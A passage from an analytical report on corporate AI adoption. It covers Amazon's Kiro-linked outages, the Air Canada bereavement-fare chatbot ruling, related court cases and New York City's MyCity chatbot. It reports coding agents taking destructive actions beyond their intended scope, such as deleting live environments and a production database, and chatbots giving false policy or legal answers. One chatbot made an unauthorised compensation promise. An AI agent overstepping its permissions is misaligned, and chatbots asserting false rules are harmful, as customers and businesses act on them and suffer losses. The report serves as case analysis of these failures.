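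Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live system. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. If the rule requires a colleague to approve each change, a second person would have had to approve Kiro's plan before it reached the live system. If a colleague only approves an engineer's access, the engineer could still give that access to an agent and leave it unsupervised.

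Kyler Middleton, a principal software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, thought the problem went beyond AI. Middleton told TechTarget that engineers should generally be unable to run commands in production, and that nobody should have so much access without peer review.

AWS has an internal report on the cause but never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon has a long-standing internal process for reviewing failures, called Correction of Error. The Stack found that Amazon publishes a full account of only about one such review a year. The internal report could settle most of what remains in dispute, including whether Kiro requested approval and who, if anyone, gave it.

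### The March 2026 retail outages

The next failures were in Amazon's retail business and affected far more people. On March 5, 2026, shoppers lost access to checkout, prices and account information for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times finding that this was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in a single week. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, and Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

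Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technical foundations, turned the following Tuesday's weekly operations meeting into a "deep dive" on the outages. Attendance is normally optional, but Treadwell asked staff to come. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", an engineering term for how much of a system one mistake can damage. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" and "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" among the contributing factors. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) reproduces these passages from the Financial Times.

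Someone removed the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, according to Roytburg, while *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) credits CNBC with reporting the deletion. The writers may have found that the claim was wrong, or may have worried about how it would look, and the two versions don't show which. If the claim was right, the deletion weakened escalation by keeping a suspected cause out of the document prepared for the people who could address it.

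In another public statement, Amazon responded to the March reports by saying that the meeting was routine and reviewed a few unrelated outages from one week. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, though Amazon did not specify which, and that other outlets kept repeating the false ones. Amazon and the news reports disagree partly because they describe different things.

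| Press reports | Amazon's statement | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted changes contributed to a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025 | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools | Yes, if the note covered several months and Amazon counted one week |
| "Gen-AI assisted changes" were a factor | None of the incidents involved AI-written code | Yes, because an engineer can act on AI advice without using AI-written code |
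| Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools | No, unless Amazon planned the rule and never adopted it |

The accounts conflict most clearly over the sign-off rule. The Financial Times attributed it to Treadwell's briefing note, and a week after the meeting Orosz still described it as in force. Amazon has denied it more than once. The rule might have been proposed in the note and dropped at the meeting, which would explain both accounts, but there is no public record of such a decision.

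Amazon did add other checks, according to internal documents reported by several news outlets. CNBC reported that Treadwell wrote of introducing "controlled friction" into changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. This was a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. NDTV reports that engineers working on those systems had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If the reset covered every change to those systems, with or without AI, Amazon could accurately deny having a new approval rule for AI users, but it would still have been requiring more human review while it wanted more AI-assisted output.

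Amazon accepts that AI played a role in only one incident, in which an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless says the cause was "unrelated to AI", and blames its own systems for letting one team's mistake do more damage than it should have. An engineer who read the old page directly might have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed the page's date or a colleague's comment below it. Someone who sees only a confident answer has fewer clues that the information is out of date. Amazon says it has fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

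### How an outage can be both user error and AI error

Outages often require several faults at once, but "user error, not AI error" presents the two as alternatives. On the reported account, the December outage required both the broad role and Kiro's plan. A narrower role would have blocked the command, and a smaller repair would have done no harm that day even with the broad role. Amazon names the role as the fault, while the newspaper's sources emphasize Kiro's plan.

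Amazon's best argument is that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any tool, or with a person typing commands by hand. This is true, but the risk also depends on how often each issues a destructive command. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers make 10,000 changes a month to live systems, and that a destructive mistake occurs once in 10,000 changes made by hand and once in 2,000 made by an agent.

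- If engineers make every change by hand, they cause one destructive change a month.
- If an agent makes half the changes, the expected number is 5,000 ÷ 10,000 + 5,000 ÷ 2,000 = 3.
- If a second person then checks every change and stops nine out of ten destructive ones, the number falls to 0.3.

In this example the agent triples the problem, and the missing review makes it ten times worse than it would be with review. Someone could fairly blame either. If the agent's error rate were the same as the engineers', moving work to it would change nothing, and "coincidence" would fairly describe its involvement. Amazon has published no error rates that would support or refute that description.

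The rates may not be equal when permissions are too broad. An experienced engineer may have permission to delete a live environment for years and never consider using it. That restraint is an informal control, and it can hide a badly configured role. An agent with the same role may treat deletion as another way to finish the task, so a role that was tolerable for people can become dangerous when an agent inherits it.

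Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, argues that responsibility lies with the engineer who fails to set limits on an agent, just as nobody blames a text editor when a programmer deletes two lines and crashes a server. That comparison is weaker than it looks, since a text editor doesn't choose which lines to delete. Orosz also says that agents can fail in ways engineers don't expect until they have seen it happen, and that companies such as Amazon encourage people to use them for as much work as possible.

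Whichever description is right, the live system carried out a destructive command without a second person's approval and without a scope limit that would have denied the role permission to delete. Amazon conceded the need for a second review when it made peer review mandatory. A scope limit is more dependable for a command like this one, because it blocks deletion every time, even when a colleague would have approved the change without reading it closely.

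### Limiting how far one error can spread

Permissions determine what a mistake can affect. An agent can have its own role, narrower than the engineer's, that lets it read settings and propose changes but not delete anything. If it needs more access, the engineer has to ask for a temporary extension, which also alerts someone that an unusual change is coming.

The separation between systems determines how far damage spreads. Amazon says the December interruption affected only one service in one of 39 regions. Three mistakes that each take down one service in one region may do less harm than a single mistake that reaches them all. In March, by contrast, Amazon said the incident involving AI advice was a user error that spread further than its systems should have allowed. Companies can also release a change to a small share of servers first and watch for trouble before continuing, which limits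 the damage even when every reviewer has missed the fault.

The length of an outage depends on how quickly engineers can undo the change that caused it. Reverting a faulty code change can take minutes if the earlier version is available. Recovering from a deleted environment takes longer because someone has to rebuild it and restore its data, which is a good reason to restrict deletion more tightly than ordinary edits.

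All of these controls slow people down. An engineer who waits for a colleague's approval deploys less that week, and the retail division tracks weekly deployments per engineer. At least until something breaks, a team that narrows its agents' permissions may look less productive on the dashboard than a team that leaves them broad.

### Whether the target contributed to the outages

The briefing note is the best evidence of a connection. If it is accurate, engineers were using AI in new ways before the company had established safeguards, so adoption had moved ahead of validation. An anonymous Amazon engineer gave Nolan a similar account, saying that people have become "so reliant on AI that essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's account from a very large company, and it describes reliance on the tools, which can develop with or without a target.

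No public record shows that the engineer in the December case used Kiro because of the 80 percent goal, or that anyone skipped a review to meet a target. One harmless question a week would have met the weekly-use target. Output goals are a more plausible source of pressure because they compete with review for time, but nobody has tied them to a particular outage either.

Similar failures happen without pressure from an employer. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using Claude Code to update a website, lost the site's live database when a setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the real system as safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support, Nolan reports, and later wrote that letting the agent make the changes from start to finish had removed safety checks. The sequence closely resembles the reported events at AWS. Skipping checks is also common among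 developers generally. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software, 96 percent did not trust AI code to be functionally correct, yet only 48 percent said they always checked it before adding it to a project, TechTarget reports.

Large outages can also happen without AI. In October 2025, two months before the Cost Explorer interruption, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite, Venmo and other services. Amazon traced it to a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget. The company also laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October and another 16,000 in January, Roytburg notes. Losing experienced staff could increase outages by itself, and could also make the remaining engineers more dependent on AI.

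To separate these causes, researchers would need incident rates for teams with high and low AI use, before and after the push began, preferably for similar systems. Amazon probably has much of the usage data, since it tracks 2,100 retail teams.

### The leaderboard and the October memo

Amazon employees padded their AI use, though the 80 percent target was probably not the main reason. An internal leaderboard called Kirorank scored staff by their activity on Kiro, and some set agents to work on unnecessary tasks to climb it. Fortune (2026) reported in May that staff were running an internal AI tool on trivial jobs. One employee told reporters that finding ways to maximize throughput "was the most fun I've had at work", according to Tech Newsday. Unlike the medical-device company's employees, who padded their use to avoid a fine, Amazon's did so to climb a ranking that employees had built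 themselves, as heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* describes.

Padding usage with agents could also be riskier than repeating a question to a chatbot, because an agent given an invented task could use its permissions to do serious damage. Human Resources Director reports that Amazon had widely deployed MeshClaw, an in-house product for building agents that can sort email and start code deployments. None of the reports on Kirorank links padding to an outage, and the leaderboard ended because of concern about computing costs.

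Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon shut down the Kirorank leaderboard in May 2026, as other companies were beginning to cap AI spending. Amazon described the leaderboard as a trial version that it had never formally approved. Tilo reports that Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalized deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, rather than counting raw tokens. This measure is harder to inflate with pointless tasks, but it still tracks how much people use AI to produce code, and an engineer could score well without checking that code carefully.

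On October 27, 2026, Amazon published a memo from its engineering leaders to its software engineers and their managers. The leaders call measures such as token use, tool adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed", mainly because they are "disconnected from what matters". They prefer long-term outcomes but concede that these arrive late and are hard to isolate. They warn that treating the measures as targets could raise costs and add complexity. But they also write that the measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and expect this to continue for some time. Terkowitz (2026) reproduces the memo in full in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*.

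The two claims are compatible. A flawed measure can still track results while nobody is trying to raise it, but it becomes less informative once people's careers depend on it. The leaders still consider it appropriate for engineers to use these measures, with care, when thinking about their careers. Tilo notes that the leaders do not say whether managers use the measures in formal reviews or promotions. Engineers who don't know may reasonably assume that managers do.

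The correlation is also less informative than it sounds. The leaders attribute it partly to rising productivity on the teams that have embraced AI most, and partly to others "falling behind", among whom they count teams that are not increasing their output metrics. If the leaders judge who is behind partly by output metrics, part of the correlation is circular. Strong teams may also have adopted AI first, or may have work that suits it. As at the medical-device company, a link between usage and results can also depend heavily on what people use the tools for.

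The memo's most useful provision is for people who find that AI doesn't help. The leaders call this "a finding, not a failing" and ask engineers to document the reasons and take them to their manager. This gives engineers a way to report tools that don't work, and it recovers some of the information that a company loses when it pushes everyone to use them. The burden of proof is uneven, though, because engineers have to explain not using AI but don't have to justify using it routinely.

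Managers are supposed to correct for this by asking why the lowest tenth of users get little from AI and checking whether the heaviest users deliver correspondingly more. With the second check, a manager could catch an engineer who uses tokens on pointless tasks, but would miss a team that doubled both its deployments and its outages unless the manager also counted the outages.

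## Air Canada's chatbot and the refund it wrongly promised

Amazon's engineers could repair the systems they had broken, but the first person to discover a public chatbot's mistake may be a customer, who can't correct it and may already have spent money because of it. Jake Moffatt bought two tickets from Air Canada after its chatbot gave a wrong answer about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers people travelling because of a death in the family. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000 (McKeen, 2024, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*).

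### The chatbot's answer and the linked page

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they submitted a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page on the airline's site. According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after travel was complete.

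Moffatt paid $794.98 (all amounts in Canadian dollars) for a flight the next day and, five days later, $845.38 for a return flight. Moffatt also phoned the airline on November 11 to ask about the discount, and an employee said each flight would cost about $380. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether Moffatt could apply for it afterward.

Moffatt applied on November 17, well within the 90 days. The airline refused because it did not allow retroactive applications. Moffatt had applied a day before the flight home, but the decision does not discuss whether this mattered under the airline's own rule.

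### The five elements of negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the legal term, but Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. A seller commits this wrong by failing to take reasonable care that what it tells people is accurate. The customer has to show that five things are more likely than not:

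1. The seller owed the customer a duty of care. Rivers found that Air Canada did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy, and an employee had admitted that its words were misleading.
3. The seller made the statement negligently. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
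4. The customer reasonably relied on it. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt said they would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Rivers believed this, since they had looked into the discount beforehand and then pursued the refund diligently.

The third finding has the least support, because Rivers did not identify a missing test or a careless edit. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, calls the lack of explanation unfortunate and suggests that the airline might have defended itself by describing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. A company can take reasonable care and still publish a wrong answer, so validation records might have helped Air Canada's defence. But only the airline could have supplied them, and it told the tribunal nothing about the chatbot.

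### Why the airline's defenses failed

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also cover a human employee on the phone. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity theory is Rivers's reading of the defense, though later summaries, including McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, present it as the airline's own argument. Rivers rejected the defense because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

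The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. This was a better argument, since the chatbot's answer included the link. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A customer who followed the link would have found a rule that contradicted the chatbot's, with no obvious way to tell which was right. Companies offer chatbots partly so that customers don't have to search through such pages.

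A third defense relied on the airline's tariff, its published contract terms, but Air Canada never gave the tribunal the relevant section. Sookman notes that the airline did not appear to rely on a website disclaimer. Brent Arnold, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, doubted that one would help much. In CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*, he said that a company would have to make the disclaimer highly visible, which would leave customers with little reason to use the chatbot. New York City's MyCity business chatbot is a better test of what disclaimers can do.

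### How the tribunal calculated the award

Moffatt claimed $880, treating the $380 bereavement fare as including taxes and fees. Rivers added these to the fare because Moffatt would have paid them on a bereavement ticket too. Air Canada offered no evidence of a different bereavement fare, so Rivers inferred that it had none and accepted the $380 figure.

| | To Toronto, as paid | To Toronto, bereavement fare | To Vancouver, as paid | To Vancouver, bereavement fare |
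|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $695.00 | $380.00 | $681.00 | $380.00 |
| Fixed charges | $62.12 | $62.12 | $67.12 | $67.12 |
| Sales tax | $37.86 | $22.11 | $97.26 | $58.13 |
| Sum | $794.98 | $464.23 | $845.38 | $505.25 |

The tribunal put the total paid at $1,630.36 and the total due at $979.48, and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the order to $812.02.

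Two of the decision's sums are wrong by $10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, as Ars Technica reported, but the decision gives $1,630.36. The bereavement price to Toronto adds up to $464.23, but the decision gives $474.23. The correct difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement price is $670.88, so Moffatt received $20 too little.

Rivers said damages were meant to put Moffatt where they would have been without the misrepresentation. Moffatt said that without it, they would not have flown at the last minute at full price. The award instead left them paying the reduced fare for flights they had taken, about what they would have paid if the airline had honored the chatbot's answer.

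### Correcting the chatbot without paying the customer

On February 5, 2023, after weeks of correspondence, Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund. The tribunal ruled just over a year later, on February 14, 2024.

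Moffatt's report reached someone who recognized the error and had it recorded for correction, but it did not lead to a refund. Air Canada told the tribunal it had provided a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture. Moffatt said they had not accepted it, and Rivers did not deduct it from the award. The coupon was worth less than a third of the damages.

A company may have different people decide whether to correct a chatbot and whether to compensate a customer. Correcting the text only requires someone to accept that it is wrong, while whoever approves a payment has to accept that the company is responsible for the loss, and may worry about claims from everyone else who read the same answer. An employee who handles complaints may be free to report a fault but not to approve a refund that the written policy forbids. This would explain what happened at Air Canada, but the tribunal's ruling does not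 identify who refused the refund or why. The airline may also have tried to settle later, though Sookman said in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* that nobody outside knows whether it did.

Correcting the text or paying Moffatt would not have helped other customers who had already received the same answer. Some may have applied for the refund, been refused and given up, especially if they had kept no screenshot. The airline would have had to compare past chats with refused applications to find them. Nothing on record suggests that it did so or that anyone asked it to.

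It is also unclear whether anyone made the correction. Ars Technica found no chatbot on Air Canada's website on the Friday after the ruling, and the airline did not answer when the publication asked whether the chatbot was still in use. If Air Canada withdrew the chatbot because of this case, it did so 15 months after Moffatt's conversation.

### Weak evidence about mandates and generative AI

No public record shows that Air Canada's leaders set a target or deadline for the chatbot or pressed staff to launch it, so the case is in the weakest of the three grades of evidence on pressure. The public record also doesn't describe any test of the chatbot before or after launch. The airline may have tested it without saying so, or may never have tested it.

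The case is also weak evidence about generative AI. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine that the company had developed it before generative AI became available. McMillan suggests that the chatbot may have matched keywords in a question to prewritten replies, one of which was out of date. However, Ars Technica notes that in March 2023 the airline's chief information officer called the chatbot an AI "experiment". Both descriptions could be accurate, since many older chatbots used machine learning to recognize a question and then displayed an answer that a person had written.

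Errors are easier to find when a chatbot's answers are prewritten. An employee can read every answer and compare it with the current policy, and correcting a line once corrects it for everyone. A generative chatbot composes its answers as it goes, so testers can only sample them, and a question that gets a correct answer today may get a wrong one tomorrow. If Air Canada's chatbot used a script, the airline could have caught this mistake far more easily than companies can catch most generative chatbot errors.

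### Later rulings on chatbots

*Moffatt* does not bind other courts, but a German court reached a similar result in May 2026 in a case that did involve generative AI. The clinic Aesthetify had an AI chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot whether the clinic's two managing directors, doctors known in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were and offered an appointment. Neither had completed specialist training. In reply to two more questions, the chatbot gave the directors specialist titles that do not exist in Germany.

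The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sent the clinic a warning letter a week later. The clinic immediately switched the chatbot off. It then instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The clinic admitted the mistake but refused to pay the association's €260 in costs or to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements recurred. Air Canada had also been willing to correct its chatbot but not to accept the legal consequences.

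The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making the claims, on pain of a fine of up to €250,000, and to pay the €260. It rejected three arguments in particular:

- The clinic said the chatbot worked autonomously. The court replied that it was a technical tool under the clinic's control, as the quick repair had shown, and not a third party.
- The clinic said it could not have foreseen the answers, because a contractor had trained the chatbot only on accurate text from the clinic. The court saw no need to prove carelessness, but added that the question was an obvious one for patients to ask and that the clinic should have made the chatbot safe on this point before launch.
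- The clinic said people know that AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' accurate profiles on the website. The court found no such general awareness and observed that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

The clinic's quick repair thus became evidence against it, because it showed how easily the clinic could have prevented the error. Leaving the false answers online would still have put the clinic in a worse position. The court also held that the repair did not remove the risk of repetition, since German law normally requires a promise backed by a penalty. Unlike Moffatt's award, which only compensated him, the order protects future patients and compensates nobody. The judgment was not final as of June 2026, and the clinic had leave to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify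 GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) says the two rulings may signal that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable, meaning without proof of carelessness, for what their website chatbots tell customers. This fits the German case better, because Rivers still required negligence, though the airline's silence made it easy to find. DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States, but a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that a legal taskforce in England concluded in July 2026 that businesses cannot avoid responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information. The taskforce's statement is not law, though English judges have adopted some of its earlier ones.

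Two other German rulings concern harm to those an AI system described, rather than to customers. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok liable for the chatbot's false claim that an association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). A Munich court treated Google's AI search summaries as Google's own content after one wrongly linked two publishers to scams. The court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves (Bastian, 2026), much as Rivers had rejected Air Canada's argument about the linked page.

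A Chinese court decided for the company. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400 US) if its answer was wrong and suggested that Liang sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports. In January 2026 the court dismissed the claim, ruling that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise. The court required proof that the developer was at fault, according to Gowling WLG, and neither side appealed.

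The Hangzhou ruling conflicts with *Moffatt* less than it first appears to. Rivers based the award on the airline's lack of care and, like the Hangzhou court, did not treat the chatbot's answer as a binding promise. Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university its developer did not run, while Moffatt had asked an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares. No developer can check in advance every fact that users might ask about, but an airline can check its chatbot's answers about refunds against its own refund policy.

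## New York City's MyCity business chatbot

New York City, like Air Canada, could have checked its chatbot against its own rules. In fall 2023 it launched the MyCity chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city regulations. The chatbot wrongly told them that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Journalists published a list of its errors in March 2024, but Mayor Eric Adams kept it online, and it ran for another 22 months until his successor shut it down.

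### A launch before the rules for evaluating AI

Adams presented the chatbot and the city's AI Action Plan at an event on October 16, 2023. City auditors later dated the chatbot's launch to September, so it may have been online before the event. The chatbot was part of MyCity Business, a website for small businesses, and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages. The city built it on Microsoft's AI services. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023), Adams told the audience that the city would limit the chatbot to official sources so that people got "accurate and correct information".

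Limiting the sources removes one cause of error, misinformation elsewhere on the internet. But a language model can still misread an official page, merge two rules into one, or invent an answer when no page covers the question. Any of these could explain the errors that followed. Allen (2024) reported in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* that neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered questions about the cause.

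The action plan promised a framework to help city agencies "carefully evaluate AI tools and associated risks" (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan*, 2023). The city introduced its first citywide AI chatbot on the same day it promised this framework.

Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, said the city had used the business community to make sure the site was right, and one business owner described taking part in usability testing. Owners can judge whether a site is easy to use, but an owner who has to ask what the law requires usually can't tell whether the answer is correct.

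### Pressure for speed without a target for the chatbot

City officials wanted the new site quickly. Fraser recalled that Kevin Kim, the commissioner of small business services, had asked how to get businesses something better "as quickly as we can". Fraser said the city then built the site within a year. Adams told the launch audience, "We must catch up, we must move faster." At a panel in March 2024, Rakesh Malhotra, whose company Nuvalence worked on the chatbot, said that Kim's team always asked, "How do we get to yes?" and that they worked through concerns, "but not as a means to slow things down". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* quotes a recording of the panel.

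The website did have a formal deadline. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 94* (2022) required an online portal for small businesses and took effect on November 1, 2023, 16 days after the launch event. But the law does not mention a chatbot or AI, so the city could have met the deadline without either. No public record shows a target or a date for the chatbot. The case therefore falls in the middle of the three grades of evidence, as documented pressure without a target.

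The law also required the portal to let owners apply for permits and licenses. Two years later, the auditors found that it still could not do this. The city had launched a feature that the law did not require before providing this one.

### The questions reporters asked

On March 29, 2024, the technology newsroom The Markup and two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented, published The Markup's tests of the chatbot. The reporters had asked it questions a landlord or shop owner might have and compared the answers with the law. After they contacted Rosalind Black, a housing director at the nonprofit Legal Services NYC, she ran her own test and found more errors, including the one about lockouts below. These examples come from The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*.

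| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept Section 8 vouchers, a form of rental assistance? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not after the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count toward the minimum wage |
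| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes |
| May a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under federal rules |

The chatbot gave inconsistent answers about whether landlords had to accept vouchers. It once told a reporter that they did, but when ten staff members each asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords did not have to.

Ten identical answers make it unlikely that the voucher error was a fluke. But the test can't provide an overall error rate, because the reporters did not say how many questions they asked and probably chose topics on which a mistake would matter. The city had advertised the chatbot as a source on "compliance with codes and regulations" and on how to avoid fines, and most of these questions were about those subjects. Andrew Rigie, who heads a trade group for the city's restaurants and bars, told The Markup that a business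 owner had already alerted him to inaccuracies.

### The mayor's defense

At a press conference on April 2, a reporter asked Adams why the chatbot was still online. He conceded that it was "wrong in some areas" but said that people have to use a technology before its makers can find all the problems. "You can't stay in the lab forever," he said, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2024).

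This argument has some merit, since real users ask questions that no tester thinks of. A Microsoft vice president had said much the same in 2023 about the company's Bing chatbot. But the argument applies best to unusual questions, and the reporters asked ordinary ones. Allen found that two days after the press conference, the chatbot was still giving the city's minimum wage as $15 an hour, though it had risen to $16 that year. An employee with a list of the city's best-known business rules could have found this error without the public's help.

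Before launching the chatbot to the public, the city could also have given it to the employees who already answered business owners' questions. They knew the rules and would have recognized many of the wrong answers.

Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an early online map service that sometimes gave drivers wrong directions before it improved. But while a driver usually notices a wrong turn within minutes, a restaurant owner who keeps the staff's tips on the chatbot's advice may not learn of the mistake until a worker files a complaint, and the owner is then liable. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible", as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*.

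Fabien Levy, a deputy mayor, objected that many of the questions had nothing to do with small business. His objection was reasonable for some of the housing questions, although a shop owner may also rent out the apartments upstairs. It was weaker for the questions about tips, cash or work schedules, and Adams himself agreed that a question about schedule changes was a small-business question.

The reports reached Mayor Adams within four days, and he said he had given the whole story to the team responsible for the chatbot. Escalation worked, at least once the errors were in the news. Adams acknowledged that what the city learned from real use might lead it to "take it down altogether". But no one at the press conference said what kind of finding, or how many errors, would be enough.

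### Disclaimers and the beta label

From the start, the chatbot's page carried a small note warning that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The page also described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". After the first article, the city rewrote the page to call the chatbot "a beta product" and to tell users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice.

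The Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran the chatbot, then cited these warnings in its defense. According to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*, a spokesperson said the "clearly marked pilot beta product" was in line with the city's principles of reliability and transparency.

The chatbot kept giving inaccurate answers after the warnings were added. On April 3, it told Offenhartz that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for refusing to cut their dreadlocks. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten. When The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes, which contradicted the disclaimer on its page.

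A disclaimer can still help if it leads people to check. There is no public data on how many users did. The city's page told them to follow the chatbot's links, but many answers had none, which made checking difficult. Checking also took away most of the chatbot's benefit. At the launch, Kim had promised owners that they would never again have to search page by page for information. Rigie told Allen that if he had to ask his lawyers whether an answer was correct, "it defeats the purpose".

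Air Canada had also expected customers to double-check its chatbot, and the ruling against the airline came six weeks before the city strengthened its warnings. "That can't happen to government," Kim said of the case at the March panel.

Developers commonly use a "beta" label to tell users that software isn't finished, as StateScoop notes. The label normally implies that the developer will either finish or abandon the product. In 2025, officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta. Without an end date or a standard to meet, the label worked as a permanent warning. The agency could also point to it after each new error, since nobody expects a test version to be right every time.

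### The 2025 expansion

In April 2024 the agency said it expected to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as soon as the following week. It improved some answers but also appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

In March 2025, while the chatbot was still in beta, the agency added articles to it from 311, the city's general information service, so that people could ask about parking, garbage collection and other services as well as business rules. Officials had intended this from the beginning. Fraser said at the launch that more than 70 percent of calls to 311 were requests for information, and that similar chatbots would eventually cover all city services.

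Los Angeles had limited its chatbots more tightly. Its chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city closely curated the content they used and that they did not rely on large language models. Such chatbots can answer fewer questions, but city staff can check their content before anyone sees it.

### What the auditors found

The comptroller, who is elected separately from the mayor, audits city agencies. On December 30, 2025, the office published a review of the whole MyCity program, which had cost more than $100 million. The chatbot was a small part of the program. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked the chatbot twice whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line. The chatbot first replied that it had no information on that, then gave a detailed answer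 when they repeated the question.

Small changes in wording also changed the chatbot's answers. It gave no useful answer about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old" but a detailed one for a "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The auditors warned that this could put people with learning disabilities or limited English at a disadvantage. The agency replied that generative AI does not always produce consistent answers, which is true but is also a reason to give fixed answers to common questions about the law.

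The auditors also obtained the agency's internal weekly reports. One covered 48 questions that the chatbot should have been able to answer. It had failed to answer 23 of them, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. The auditors do not explain how the agency chose the 48 questions. It may have picked them because they looked like problems, so the result does not show how often the chatbot failed overall.

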